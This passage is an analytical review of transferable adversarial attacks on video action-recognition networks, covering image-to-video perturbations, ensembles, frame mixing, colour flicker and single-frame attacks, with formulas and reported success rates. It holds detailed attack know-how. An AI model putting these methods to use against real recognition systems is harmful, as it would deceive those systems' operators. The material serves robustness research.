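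The choice of image classifier matters a lot. ResNet-101 is 26 points ahead of VGG-16 on UCF-101 and 20 points ahead on Kinetics-400. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the target networks, which are all 3D ResNets and so may compute features more like those of a 2D ResNet. If this were the only reason, ResNet-101 would lose its advantage against video networks of another design, and no image classifier of another design would do as well as ResNet-101 against the 3D ResNets.

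A result from Wang and colleagues is evidence against this. They ran I2V on DenseNet-121, an image classifier in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block, and it succeeded on 81.7% of the Kinetics-400 videos. This average covers only the four non-local and SlowFast networks. (They list it beside attacks computed on a TPN, which exclude the TPNs as targets, and with 400 videos an average can round to 81.69% over four networks but not over six.) In their own run of I2V with ResNet-101, the average over the same four networks works out to 68.6%. The DenseNet therefore did 13 points better than the ResNet, even though the targets were built on ResNets.

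DenseNets and ResNets both have shortcut connections, which AlexNet and VGG-16 lack. Perhaps gradients that flow through these connections produce perturbations that transfer better. Testing this would require a larger set of classifiers, some with shortcut connections and some without, all with similar accuracy on ImageNet.

### Several surrogates at once

An attacker who does not know which image classifier resembles the target most can use several. The hope is that a perturbation which disturbs four different classifiers exploits something they share, and that the target shares it too. In the ensemble version of I2V, the attacker simply adds up the cosines for *N* classifiers and minimises the sum:

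$$\min_{\delta^i}\; \sum_{n=1}^{N} \cos\!\big(g^n_l(x^i+\delta^i),\, g^n_l(x^i)\big) \quad \text{with} \quad \|\delta^i\|_\infty \leq \epsilon.$$

The four classifiers together did far better than the average single surrogate, but beat ResNet-101 alone by only 3.6 points on UCF-101 and 2.9 on Kinetics-400. The ensemble did better than ResNet-101 in seven of the twelve combinations of dataset and target network, equally well in one and worse in four. In the run by Wang and colleagues, it averaged 74.1% against the four non-local and SlowFast networks on Kinetics-400, less than DenseNet-121 alone. Someone with limited computing time would have gained more from looking for a good surrogate than from adding mediocre ones.

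Weighting the classifiers equally can explain why the ensemble sometimes does worse than its best member. Suppose that raising one pixel value slightly would change the cosine at a rate of −0.3 in ResNet-101, +0.2 in each of AlexNet and SqueezeNet, and 0 in VGG-16. The rates add up to +0.1, so the attacker lowers the value, even though raising it would reduce the cosine in ResNet-101, the best guide to the target. If the cosine of ResNet-101 counted double, the sum would be −0.2 and the attacker would raise the value.

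Wei and colleagues took up the question of weights in a journal version of their work, *Adaptive Cross-Modal Transferable Adversarial Attacks From Images to Videos* (2024), in which the weighting is adaptive. In general terms, such an attack minimises

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n \cos\!\big(g^n_l(x^i+\delta^i),\, g^n_l(x^i)\big),$$

where the weights *w*ₙ respond to the course of the attack instead of all being 1. One use for them is to stop a classifier with steep gradients from drowning out the rest. Another is to shift effort toward a classifier whose features have hardly moved. Without queries, however, the weights can depend only on what happens inside the surrogates. They can balance the ensemble, but nothing tells the attacker which member most resembles the target.

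Research on attacks between image classifiers gives some idea of the possible gain. *An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2023) reports that adaptive weighting improved the results whatever the number of surrogates, and that going from two surrogates to four raised average success by about 20%. The type of surrogate also mattered, since perturbations made only on convolutional networks transferred poorly to vision transformers, while those made only on transformers still transferred well to convolutional networks. All four classifiers in I2V's ensemble are convolutional, which suits the targets in these experiments, but including transformers might help the perturbations transfer more widely.

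More elaborate ensemble methods do not always raise the success rate. In a benchmark of image attacks, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a plain ensemble of four convolutional classifiers had an average success rate of 66.8%, and SVRE, a method that reduces the disagreement between the surrogates' gradients, had 66.2%. These averages include the surrogates themselves, which both methods fool nearly every time. On the benchmark's four transformer-type networks, which were not surrogates, both methods averaged about 54%. SVRE is not a weighting scheme like the adaptive version of I2V, so this result is not direct evidence against adaptive I2V. Still, a gain of a few points from a more elaborate ensemble needs a careful comparison with the plain sum.

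### How precise the rates are

Gains of a few points are hard to establish with the samples used here. Wei and colleagues tested one video per class, or 101 videos for UCF-101 and 400 for Kinetics-400. If one treats these as a random sample, the usual 95% interval for a success rate *p* measured on *n* videos is roughly

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Against a single video network, a rate of 62% on 101 videos has a margin of error of 9.5 points either way, and a rate of 75% on 400 videos has a margin of 4.2 points. An average over six networks is more precise, but less precise than a rate from six times as many videos, because the attacker uses the same videos each time and a video that is easy to disturb tends to fool several networks at once. For ResNet-101, the margin of the average is between 4 and 9.5 points on UCF-101 and between 2 and 4 points on Kinetics-400, depending on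 how closely the outcomes agree across networks.

ResNet-101's lead over VGG-16 and I2V's lead over DR are both well outside these margins, but the ensemble's lead over ResNet-101 is not. If the ensemble and ResNet-101 were tested on the same videos, counting the videos that only one of them fooled could settle whether the ensemble is better. That count requires results for individual videos, and the published tables contain only rates.

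A rerun offers another check. Wang and colleagues applied the released I2V code to the same types of video network, again with one randomly chosen video per class. The averages over the six networks came out as follows, in percent:

| Surrogate | UCF-101, original | UCF-101, rerun | Kinetics-400, original | Kinetics-400, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 42.7 | 39.4 | 58.2 | 57.8 |
| ResNet-101 | 62.0 | 61.2 | 75.0 | 75.8 |
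| SqueezeNet | 38.6 | 36.3 | 54.3 | 55.4 |
| VGG-16 | 35.8 | 36.6 | 55.3 | 56.4 |
| All four together | 65.7 | 68.2 | 77.9 | 78.8 |

No average changed by more than 3.3 points. The ensemble again outperformed ResNet-101 on both datasets, this time by 6.9 and 3.0 points, so its advantage is probably real, though small.

Individual rates were less stable. The largest change was in the ensemble's rate against TPN-101 on UCF-101, which rose from 52.5% to 61.4% in the rerun. In the original results, this was the ensemble's worst case relative to ResNet-101 alone, which it trailed by 9 points. In the rerun, it led by 2 points. The original gap amounted to a difference of nine videos, which is too small to support a theory such as that the weaker classifiers are especially misleading about TPN-101.

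I2V makes no random choices, since it always starts from the same constant. Given the same clips and network weights, it should produce almost the same perturbations every time. The nine-video difference must therefore come from the selection of videos or clips, or from the networks. Selection alone would be enough to explain it, because two independent samples of 101 videos would differ by 9 points or more about one time in five, and the 9-point change was the largest of 30 on UCF-101. The typical change there was about 4 points, less than expected from two independent samples. On Kinetics-400, with four times as many videos, no rate changed by more than 5 points.

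Larger samples would be easy to test, since UCF-101 has more than 13,000 clips and the attack needs only an image classifier and a few thousand passes per clip. Testing ten videos per class instead of one would reduce the margin of error for a single UCF-101 rate from about 9.5 points to 3, enough to tell whether a change to the ensemble is worth its extra computation.

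## What temporal aggregation does to a perturbation

I2V treats each frame as a separate image, but a video network combines the frames. Perturbations that are effective on individual frames can then reinforce one another or cancel out. The attacker cannot observe this on an image classifier, which has no operation that combines frames.

### Averages and differences over time

Suppose an attacker adds 8 grey levels to the same pixel in three successive frames. A filter that averages the three frames preserves the full change, since (8 + 8 + 8)/3 = 8. If the attacker alternates the sign, the average change is only (8 − 8 + 8)/3, or about 2.7. A filter that subtracts each frame from the next cancels the constant change and turns the alternating one into a change of 16.

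| Filter | Weights | Response to +8, +8, +8 | Response to +8, −8, +8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of three frames | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 8 | 2.7 |
| Middle frame only | 0, 1, 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Difference between neighbours | −1, 1 | 0 | 16 |

(The table gives sizes and leaves out signs.) In general, a filter with weights *w*₁ to *w*ₙ responds to changes δ₁ to δₙ with

$$r = \sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k\,\delta_k, \qquad |r| \leq \epsilon \sum_{k=1}^{n} |w_k|.$$

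The response reaches this limit when every change uses the full budget and has the same sign as its weight, or when every sign is reversed. The best temporal pattern therefore depends on the signs of the filter's weights. These signs differ between filters in a 3D convolution layer, so no single pattern is best against every filter in a network, let alone every network.

Newly inflated filters average the frames equally, so they respond most strongly to changes that are the same in every frame, but training alters them. Xie, Sun and colleagues (2017), in *Rethinking Spatiotemporal Feature Learning*, examined the weights of an I3D network after training on Kinetics. In the lowest layers, the weights for neighbouring frames were close to zero, so these filters behaved much as in the middle row of the table. Only the higher layers made substantial use of neighbouring frames.

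However, higher layers combine features, and the arithmetic for pixels does not apply exactly to them. For instance, brightening and darkening the same pixels may both weaken the response to a violin's outline. A perturbation that alternates between the two can then have the same effect on that feature in every frame, and averaging over time would preserve the effect.

### Pooling and attention

The simplest video networks run an image network on each frame and average the results. Because the averaging comes last, it can cancel opposite errors in the results but not opposite pixel changes. Suppose "violin" scores 3 in each of three frames. In each frame, the attack raises a different wrong class to 5, and that class scores 1 in the other two frames. The image network misclassifies every frame. After averaging, "violin" still scores 3 and each wrong class scores only (5 + 1 + 1)/3, or about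 2.3, so the video network classifies the video correctly.

I2V does not target a particular wrong class, so its objective does not push the frames toward the same one. Its perturbations probably still agree to some extent. Kim, Son and colleagues found in *Breaking Temporal Consistency* that an image classifier computes very similar features for neighbouring frames of a clean video, and similar frames should lead to similar errors.

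*Robustness Evaluation for Video Models with Reinforcement Learning* suggests that 3D convolution is harder than simple averaging to attack with patterns from image models. The query attack V-BAD needed 2,450 queries on average against TSN, which averages the features of separate frames, and succeeded on 84% of UCF-101 videos. Against C3D, which uses 3D convolution throughout, it needed 4,890 queries and succeeded on 75%. The gap on HMDB-51 was similar. But the two networks also differ in other ways, and a query attack is only indirect evidence about transfer.

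Attention over time also computes an average, but its weights depend on the frames themselves. In a simplified form with one relevance score *s* and one feature vector *v* per frame, the output is

$$y = \sum_{t} a_t v_t, \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{s_t}}{\sum_{u} e^{s_u}}.$$

If three frames have equal attention scores, each has a weight of one third. If a perturbation raises one frame's score by 2, that frame's weight rises to 79%, and its damaged features dominate the output. If the perturbation lowers the score by 2, the weight falls to 6%, and the damage nearly disappears. Even an attacker who uses an image transformer as a surrogate can't tell which will happen, because that model computes attention only among the patches of one image.

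### Attacking a single frame

Networks can also depend on some frames much more than on others. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Just One Moment*, measured this by perturbing one frame of a 32-frame clip and leaving the other 31 unchanged. They had full access to the video networks, so their results concern what a temporal weakness allows and say nothing directly about transfer from image models. They used BIM with 30 steps on 4,000 Kinetics-400 videos and attacked I3D, SlowFast and ir-CSN, a deeper 3D network that separates its convolutions by channel to save computation. On the most vulnerable frame of each network, the attack succeeded on the following percentages of videos:

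| Target | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 83 | 95 | 99 | 100 |
| SlowFast | 73 | 90 | 96 | 98 |
| ir-CSN | 60 | 79 | 91 | 97 |

In I3D, the vulnerable frames were 3, 7, 11 and so on up to 31, because of the first two layers. The first convolution covers five frames at a time and moves forward two frames at each step, and the pooling layer after it keeps every second result, which leaves windows centred on frames 1, 5, 9 and so on. Within each window, the average weight magnitudes were 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.10, so the last frame, two places after the centre, had more than half the total weight.

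SlowFast was most vulnerable at frames 1, 5, 9 and so on up to 29. These are the only frames that enter both pathways, because in this version of the network the Fast pathway takes all 32 frames and the Slow pathway takes every fourth one. The first layers of ir-CSN skip no frames, and its vulnerability was much more even across frames. With a budget of 16, the attack against ir-CSN succeeded on at least 75.4% of videos whichever frame it changed.

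Uneven weighting does not make I2V weaker, because the L∞ budget applies to each pixel value separately, so perturbing frames that hardly matter leaves no less budget for those that do. But skipping frames does change the temporal pattern that a layer receives. If a perturbation's sign flips every frame, it is the same on frames 1, 5 and 9, so the Slow pathway receives a constant change while the Fast pathway receives an alternating one. To make the change alternate in the Slow pathway, the attacker would have to flip the sign every four frames, which the Fast pathway would receive as a slow variation.

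Fifteen people also compared attacked videos with the originals. They reported a difference less often than for pairs of identical videos, although they could easily spot the stronger perturbations when they saw the attacked frame as a still. At 25 or 30 frames per second, the attacked frame is on screen for only 33 to 40 milliseconds.

### Attacking with colour flicker

The opposite design uses every frame but no spatial pattern. Pony, Naeh and Mannor (2020), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks*, added one constant to all red values in a frame, one to all green values and one to all blue values. For an I3D network with clips of 90 frames, the whole perturbation consists of 270 numbers, whereas an ordinary perturbation of the same clip has about 13.5 million. They too had full access to the network. To find the numbers, they minimised

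$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \ell\big(F(X_n+\delta),\, t_n\big) + \lambda\big(\beta_1 D_1(\delta) + \beta_2 D_2(\delta)\big),$$

where *F* is the video network, *Xₙ* a video and *tₙ* its original label. The loss ℓ falls as a wrong class overtakes the original one. *D*₁ penalises large colour shifts, and *D*₂ penalises abrupt changes between frames. With *N* = 1, the result is a flicker made for one video.

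Such a flicker fooled I3D on every video tested, with an average change of about 1% of the intensity range, or 2.6 grey levels. A single flicker applied to all videos fooled it on 93% of them, but needed shifts of up to 20% of the range, or 51 grey levels. When Pony and colleagues limited the shifts to 5%, slightly below the usual limit of 16 grey levels, the single flicker succeeded on only 26%.

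They also tested whether the arrangement of the values mattered. At the 20% limit, randomly rearranging the same values across frames and colour channels cut the success rate on I3D from 93% to 42%. The arrangement evidently contributes a lot, though part of the drop may come from mixing the colours. Any strong flicker also does considerable damage, since the rearranged version still succeeded 42% of the time, and random flicker that used only the two most extreme values of the optimised one succeeded 48% of the time.

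Pony and colleagues describe the attack as unnoticeable in some cases, but people detected it easily in the viewing test by Hwang, Kim and colleagues.

An ImageNet classifier is a poor surrogate for designing flicker attacks. It processes each frame separately, as a photograph with a slight tint, so its features don't depend on the order of the tints. A flicker that works well on a video network could therefore have almost no effect on those features.

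### What a frame-wise attack gives up

Hwang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks*, compared three ways to spread a perturbation over a clip. The first was one pattern repeated in every frame, the second a separate pattern for each frame, and the third a perturbation optimised over the whole clip. They used 1,900 Kinetics-400 videos that all four of their target networks classified correctly, a budget of 4, and gradients from the target itself. Success rates in percent follow from the accuracies they report:

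| Target | One repeated pattern | Separate frames | Whole clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 82.1 | 99.0 | 99.7 |
| SlowFast | 72.5 | 94.3 | 97.7 |
| ir-CSN | 73.4 | 88.2 | 91.7 |
| X3D | 91.7 | 97.6 | 98.2 |

Optimising the frames together raised the fooling rate by at most 3.5 points over perturbing each frame separately, even against networks with 3D convolution. Repeating one pattern in every frame lowered the rate by much more, probably because a single pattern has to suit every frame and gives the attacker far fewer values to choose. But separate perturbations already had fooling rates close to 100%, which left little room for improvement, and a weaker attack might benefit more from optimising the frames together.

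The separate perturbations in this test also had an advantage over I2V's, because the attacker computed each one through the video network, whose gradient depends on the frame's place in the clip. In another test, the researchers attacked a whole clip, then filled every position with one of its attacked frames. Accuracy on these motionless clips was 46 to 61%, against 62 to 69% for motionless clips made from clean frames. The perturbation lost most of its effect even though it was still on the frame it was computed for.

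I2V ignores the order of the frames, so it cannot produce such position-specific patterns or benefit from them. This also means that a defence that shuffles the frames has no order-dependent pattern to disrupt.

### Frames that the network never receives

A video contains many more frames than a network takes in, and the attacker may not know which ones it will use. *Deep Analysis of CNN Based Spatio Temporal Representations for Action Recognition* (2021) distinguishes dense sampling, which takes closely spaced frames from a short stretch, from uniform sampling, which spreads them over the whole video. *Temporal Relational Reasoning in Videos* (2017), for example, divides a video into equal segments and takes one frame from each, up to eight in all. A ten-second video at 30 frames per second has 300 frames, so a perturbation in one random frame would reach this network less than 3% of the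 time.

A frame-wise attack can deal with this by perturbing every frame, since each perturbation works independently of the rest. Perturbing every frame of the ten-second video with I2V would take about nine times as much computation as perturbing a 32-frame clip. Wei and colleagues avoided the problem in their experiments by perturbing the frames that already made up the clip.

Sampling causes more trouble for an attack that relies on a temporal pattern. If the network takes every second frame, an alternating change becomes constant. The averaging filter from the earlier example then passes all 8 grey levels instead of 2.7, and the difference filter returns 0 instead of 16.

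Even when a network takes every frame, the attacker may not be able to predict where its clip starts. To account for this, Pony and colleagues randomly shifted their universal flicker in time while optimising it, which reduced its success on I3D from 93% to 83%. Hwang, Kim and colleagues exploited the four-frame cycle of I3D and SlowFast. They placed one universal pattern in four of every 32 frames, chosen so that one would always fall on a vulnerable position. A pattern computed from 1,000 videos succeeded on more than 70% of test videos, but it used perturbation budgets of 32 to 64, two to four times the usual size.

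### How much the targets need time

All these obstacles matter less if the target hardly uses temporal information. Xie and colleagues trained I3D on videos in normal order and then tested it on reversed ones. *Temporal Relational Reasoning in Videos* compared a network that averages frame features with one that combines them in order. *VidConv* (2022) compared an image network applied to each frame with the same network plus a branch that links frames over time. The results, as accuracy in percent, were:

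| Comparison | UCF-101 | Kinetics | Something-Something |
|---|---|---|---|
| I3D, normal order → reversed (Xie and colleagues) | – | 71.1 → 71.1 | 45.8 → 15.2 |
| Averaged → ordered features (*Temporal Relational Reasoning in Videos*) | 82.7 → 83.8 | 63.3 → 63.2 | 19.5 → 34.4 |
| Separate frames → temporal branch (*VidConv*) | – | 72.2 → 73.2 | 39.8 → 58.2 |

The *VidConv* figures are for the second version of Something-Something. The others are for the first version, which has the same number of classes but half as many videos. The ordered-features test used 200 Kinetics classes instead of 400. In each comparison, order and temporal links add almost nothing on UCF-101 and Kinetics but a great deal on Something-Something.

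Reversal is a mild test because a reversed clip still contains motion. A harsher test repeats a single frame for the whole clip. Huang, Ramanathan and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes a Video a Video*, ran this test on C3D, and its accuracy on individual clips fell from 79% to 54% on UCF-101 and from 47% to 31% on Kinetics. They argued that most of the loss came from unfamiliar input and uninformative frames, so they trained a generator to produce plausible motion from one frame and let C3D choose the frame on which it was most confident. The losses shrank to 6 and 5 points respectively. For about 40% of the UCF-101 classes and 35% of the Kinetics classes, accuracy came within one point of the original without any motion from the video.

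People can also recognise most action classes without seeing the frames in order. In *Only Time Can Tell*, Sevilla-Lara, Zha and colleagues (2019) showed annotators shuffled videos, with successive frames on alternate sides of the screen to avoid creating false motion. They selected 32 of the 400 Kinetics classes and 18 of the 174 Something-Something classes as needing temporal information. Sneezing, for instance, was hard to tell from yawning. The two shares are not directly comparable because the researchers required a larger drop in accuracy for Something-Something. Many Something-Something classes remained recognisable out of order, although the dataset was designed to prevent guessing from appearance.

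The same weakness persists in tests of video-language models, which answer questions about a video in words. *What Happens When* (2025) reports that two sizes of a recent model kept more than 82% of their accuracy on nine benchmarks when the frames were shuffled. *Moment-Video* (2026), a benchmark about very brief events, is somewhat more sensitive to frame order. Shuffling lowered three models' accuracy by 2.4 to 7.9 points, from a starting range of only 18 to 27%.

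Wei and colleagues measured I2V only on UCF-101 and Kinetics-400, and success rates on these datasets probably overstate how well frame-wise attacks would work against a network that depends on motion. In Something-Something, for example, a clip of a cup might be labelled "Moving something down". If a perturbation makes the cup look like a telephone, the network's answer stays the same as long as it can still follow the object.

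However, networks that depend on motion are not necessarily safer. Perturbations that differ from frame to frame may add false movement, and an attacker can also exploit a network's reliance on frame order. When Xie and colleagues tested networks on reversed Something-Something videos, I3D scored 15.2%, compared with 35.2% for a version without 3D convolution. Besides removing useful information, reversal probably turned evidence for "left to right" into evidence for "right to left". An attacker with access to such a network could try to cause the same confusion while leaving the objects recognisable, but an ImageNet classifier provides no gradient toward it.

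## Optimising the perturbation over the whole clip

An image classifier cannot combine frames, but an attacker can average frames before they enter the classifier, or compare the features it returns for different frames. Wang and colleagues do both in their extension of I2V. They average random pairs of frames and attack the averages, which amounts to frame mixing. They call this step global interaction enhancement. They also make the features of neighbouring frames less alike, which they call local correlation disturbance (LCD). The classifiers, layers, budget and 60 Adam steps are the same as in I2V, but the attacker clips the perturbation after every step.

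### Frame mixing

Averaging two frames pixel by pixel gives a picture like a double exposure. If the attacker has added δⁱ to frame *i* and δʲ to frame *j*, the average changes by half the sum of the two perturbations. Frame mixing minimises the cosine similarity between the features of the attacked and the clean averages:

$$L_{\text{mix}} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P} \cos\!\Big(g_l\big(m^{ij}+\tfrac{1}{2}(\delta^i+\delta^j)\big),\; g_l(m^{ij})\Big), \qquad m^{ij}=\tfrac{1}{2}(x^i+x^j).$$

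*P* is a random set of pairs. In the general version, the attacker may mix any number of frames with any non-negative weights that add up to 1. I2V is the special case in which one frame has all the weight. Wang and colleagues settled on two frames, equal weights and three random combinations. They compute the features of the clean averages once, in advance.

The meaning of "three combinations" is not quite clear. Taken literally, it means that the attacker draws three of the 496 possible pairs in a 32-frame clip, so at most six frames get a gradient at each step. If the pairs change every time, each frame takes part in about 11 of the 60 steps. But Wang and colleagues warn that more combinations would take a lot of computation, and this warning makes more sense if the attacker pairs every frame with three others. That would require 96 averages per step, three times as many images as I2V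 processes.

The formula makes frame mixing favour perturbations that agree across the clip, which a filter averaging over time preserves, though Wang and colleagues do not discuss this. The loss depends only on the sum of δⁱ and δʲ, so both frames receive the same gradient from their shared average. Opposite changes to the same pixel in the two frames cancel and leave the cosine at its maximum of 1, while equal changes remain in full. Each perturbation must also work on an image that contains traces of another frame, which probably keeps it from fitting one frame too closely, much as input diversity does.

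Wang and colleagues instead credit "more diverse and stronger gradients". Using VGG-16 on 400 Kinetics-400 videos, they found that mixing produced larger gradients than I2V and a higher classification loss on the non-local network NL-101. Larger gradients explain little, because Adam divides each gradient by its recent magnitude. The higher loss on NL-101 is more relevant, but it is mostly further evidence that the attack transfers better.

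### Local correlation disturbance

Neighbouring frames of a clean video have similar features, and many video networks use the small differences between them as evidence of motion. LCD tries to disrupt this relation by lowering the average similarity of neighbouring attacked frames:

$$L_{\text{adj}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1} \cos\!\big(g_l(x^i+\delta^i),\; g_l(x^{i+1}+\delta^{i+1})\big).$$

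The attacker then minimises

$$L_{\text{mix}} + \lambda L_{\text{adj}} \quad \text{with} \quad \lambda = 0.01.$$

LCD is the only part of the attack that depends on the order of the frames, since mixing draws its pairs from anywhere in the clip. Even so, the loss would be the same if the clip ran backwards.

The attacker can measure the similarity of neighbouring frames only in the image classifier, so Wang and colleagues checked whether a video network gives comparable values. They computed this similarity for 400 clean Kinetics-400 videos, using the four classifiers and TPN-101, which they chose because it keeps the number of frames constant. The average Pearson correlation with TPN-101 was 0.913 for AlexNet, 0.933 for SqueezeNet, 0.941 for VGG-16 and 0.997 for ResNet-101.

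High correlations are expected here, because almost any network will compute similar features for two frames when little moves between them and different features when the camera cuts to another scene. The correlation for ResNet-101 may be so high because TPN's early layers process single frames and normally start from an ImageNet ResNet's weights. The attacker needs to know whether a perturbation that lowers the similarity in the image classifier also lowers it in the video network, and a correlation on clean videos doesn't show this. Wang and colleagues do not report the similarity of neighbouring frames after the attack, with or without LCD.

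The small weight also makes it hard to see how LCD works. The attacked layers have no negative activations, so both losses lie between 0 and 1, and LCD can change the total by at most 0.01. LCD may matter most at the start. As in I2V, the first gradient is tiny because the attacked pictures are almost identical to the clean ones. Neighbouring frames already differ a little, so LCD could set the direction of the first step or so before mixing takes over.

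### What each part adds

Wang and colleagues tested the two parts separately and together. The table shows the average success rate (%) over the six video networks. The baseline is their own run of I2V.

| Dataset | Surrogate | I2V | I2V + LCD | Mixing | Mixing + LCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101 | AlexNet | 39.4 | 43.1 | 41.6 | 45.9 |
| UCF-101 | ResNet-101 | 61.2 | 67.3 | 63.5 | 68.8 |
| UCF-101 | SqueezeNet | 36.3 | 36.8 | 41.9 | 44.6 |
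| UCF-101 | VGG-16 | 36.6 | 38.6 | 44.1 | 46.7 |
| UCF-101 | All four | 68.2 | – | – | 72.6 |
| Kinetics-400 | AlexNet | 57.8 | 58.8 | 59.3 | 62.3 |
| Kinetics-400 | ResNet-101 | 75.8 | 77.6 | 78.6 | 79.6 |
| Kinetics-400 | SqueezeNet | 55.4 | 54.8 | 61.0 | 62.3 |
| Kinetics-400 | VGG-16 | 56.4 | 58.8 | 66.0 | 69.5 |
| Kinetics-400 | All four | 78.8 | – | – | 82.3 |

The evidence that using both helps is fairly strong. The gain appears in every row of the table and in 58 of the 60 combinations of surrogate, dataset and target network. VGG-16 gains the most, 10 points on UCF-101 and 13 on Kinetics-400, mostly from mixing.

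Across the four single classifiers, mixing alone adds an average of 4.4 points on UCF-101 and 4.9 on Kinetics-400, while LCD alone adds 3.1 and 1.2. LCD clearly beats mixing only with ResNet-101 on UCF-101, where it makes its largest gain, 6.1 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that LCD works well with ResNet-101 and poorly with SqueezeNet because ResNet-101's frame similarities correlate more closely with TPN-101's. But LCD helped AlexNet more than SqueezeNet on both datasets, even though AlexNet has the lowest correlation of all.

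LCD's benefit also depends on its weight. With VGG-16 and no mixing, a weight of 0.01 raised success over plain I2V by 2.0 points on UCF-101 and 2.3 on Kinetics-400. A weight of 0.1 lowered it by 1.5 points on UCF-101 and 0.1 on Kinetics-400, while 0.001 raised it by 0.7 on UCF-101 and lowered it by 0.1 on Kinetics-400. A gain of 2 points on UCF-101 is 12 more successes in 606 attacks. Since Wang and colleagues chose the weight using the same six target networks, LCD's true effect is probably somewhat smaller than the reported gains.

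Mixing is less sensitive to its settings. With VGG-16, the attack succeeded on 44 to 45% of UCF-101 videos and about 66% of Kinetics-400 videos, whether it used two, three or four combinations of two frames. Averaging three frames at a time lowered these rates slightly, to 43% and 64%. Averaging more frames does not seem to help, perhaps because the picture becomes too blurred to resemble anything the video network receives.

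Mixing and LCD together also helped less against TPN than against the non-local networks. Averaged over all surrogates, including the ensemble, they added about 9 points against the non-local networks on both datasets, but 6 points on UCF-101 and 4 on Kinetics-400 against TPN. This would fit an attack that works partly because its perturbation survives averaging over time, since TPN's early layers do not combine frames. The evidence is weak, because the attack already did so well against TPN on Kinetics-400 that it had less room to improve, and the figures for individual targets do not separate the effect of mixing from that of LCD.

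### A better classifier adds more

Wang and colleagues' results for DenseNet-121 cover only the four non-local and SlowFast networks on Kinetics-400. Recomputing the other surrogates' averages for the same four targets gives, in percent:

| Surrogate | I2V | Mixing + LCD | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 51.1 | 65.9 | 14.8 |
| SqueezeNet | 54.2 | 61.1 | 6.9 |
| AlexNet | 55.0 | 60.0 | 5.0 |
| ResNet-101 | 68.6 | 74.0 | 5.4 |
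| First four together | 74.1 | 79.3 | 5.2 |
| DenseNet-121 | 81.7 | 84.0 | 2.3 |

Plain I2V with DenseNet-121 outperforms the full method with any of the older classifiers, or with all four together. An attacker using plain I2V with VGG-16 gains 15 points by adding mixing and LCD, but 31 by switching to DenseNet-121 instead. For an attacker starting with ResNet-101, the gains are 5 and 13 points.

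With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, mixing alone added 0.9 points. LCD alone added 0.3 points, or five more successes in 1,600 attacks, which is too small a gain to support Wang and colleagues' claim that it "verifies the effectiveness of LCD". The gains were smaller than with VGG-16 partly because an attack that already succeeds 82% of the time has less room to improve. But mixing and LCD together also turned a smaller share of failures into successes, 13% compared with 30% for VGG-16. They seem to compensate for weaknesses in poor surrogates that a good one does not have. Adding ResNet-101 to DenseNet-121 raised the full method's success rate to 85.5%.

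### Keeping the attack consistent over time

Li, Ni and Pang (2025) argue for the opposite approach in *Temporal Consistency Constrained Transferable Adversarial Attacks with Background Mixup for Action Recognition*. They object that lowering the similarity of neighbouring frames, as Wang and colleagues do, makes the direction of the attack vary from frame to frame, so some updates may undo others. Their attack keeps the updates aligned, but it assumes a better-equipped attacker, with a surrogate video network and labelled videos of the same actions.

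The attack exploits the link between actions and places, such as surfing and the sea. It has four stages:

1. The attacker takes one video from each action class and uses a segmentation network to remove people and objects, which leaves a background frame for each class.
2. The attacker fine-tunes the surrogate to recognise these backgrounds as extra classes, alongside the actions.
3. A second network, the Mixer, chooses a background for each frame of the video under attack. The attacker blends 80% of the frame with 20% of the background.
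4. Starting from this blend, the attacker takes ten PGD steps of 1.6 grey levels, which push the prediction towards the action that the background came from. Every pixel value must end up within 16 grey levels of the original.

The limit in the last stage leaves only a faint trace of the background. A 20% blend changes each pixel value by a fifth of the difference between frame and background, so the limit reduces the change wherever the two differ by more than 80 grey levels.

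Li and colleagues enforce consistency in two places. They train the Mixer by reinforcement learning, and part of its reward depends on choosing similar backgrounds for neighbouring frames. During the PGD steps, they also reward similar gradients. If *qᵗ* is the gradient of the attack loss with respect to frame *t*, the attacker maximises

$$L_{\text{back}} + \beta\,\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \cos(q^t, q^{t+1}) \quad \text{with} \quad \beta = 0.1,$$

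where *L*_back is the loss that favours the background's action class. The constraint applies to the direction in which the attacker changes each frame, and says nothing directly about the features of the attacked frames.

On UCF-101, the full attack succeeded on 66.3% of videos on average when the surrogate and target had different designs. Without the reward for similar backgrounds the rate was 61.4%, and without the gradient term it was 55.5%. A gain of 11 points from the gradient term is larger than anything LCD achieved, but it is confined to a narrow range of β. Averaging the published rates over the same twelve pairs of surrogate and target gives, to the nearest percent:

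| β | no gradient term | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, % | 56 | 53 | 58 | 66 | 53 | 43 |

Doubling the chosen weight, β, slightly more than cancels the gain. Li and colleagues selected β on the same networks they report results on, so an attacker who could not test on the target might easily pick a value that weakens the attack.

Part of the Mixer's training reward comes from fooling three other models, which Li and colleagues call "black-box target models". If these are among the networks used to measure the attack's success, the attacker has already used the targets' outputs, so its success there is not due to transfer alone.

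### Do the two findings conflict?

The two aims are incompatible when taken to extremes. Suppose a violinist sits almost still, so neighbouring frames are nearly identical. If every update is the same for both frames, they end up with the same perturbation and almost the same features, which LCD is meant to prevent.

The actual attacks are far from these extremes. Wang and colleagues give LCD a weight of only 0.01 and combine it with mixing, which gives both frames of a pair the same gradient. Most of their method therefore encourages agreement between frames, though they present the whole method as a way to disrupt the video's temporal structure.

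The choice of surrogate may explain much of the remaining disagreement. An image classifier tends to produce similar gradients for similar frames, so aligning the gradients further would probably add little. In a video network, the gradient also depends on a frame's position in the clip. Some of that variation is specific to the surrogate, and suppressing it could improve transfer.

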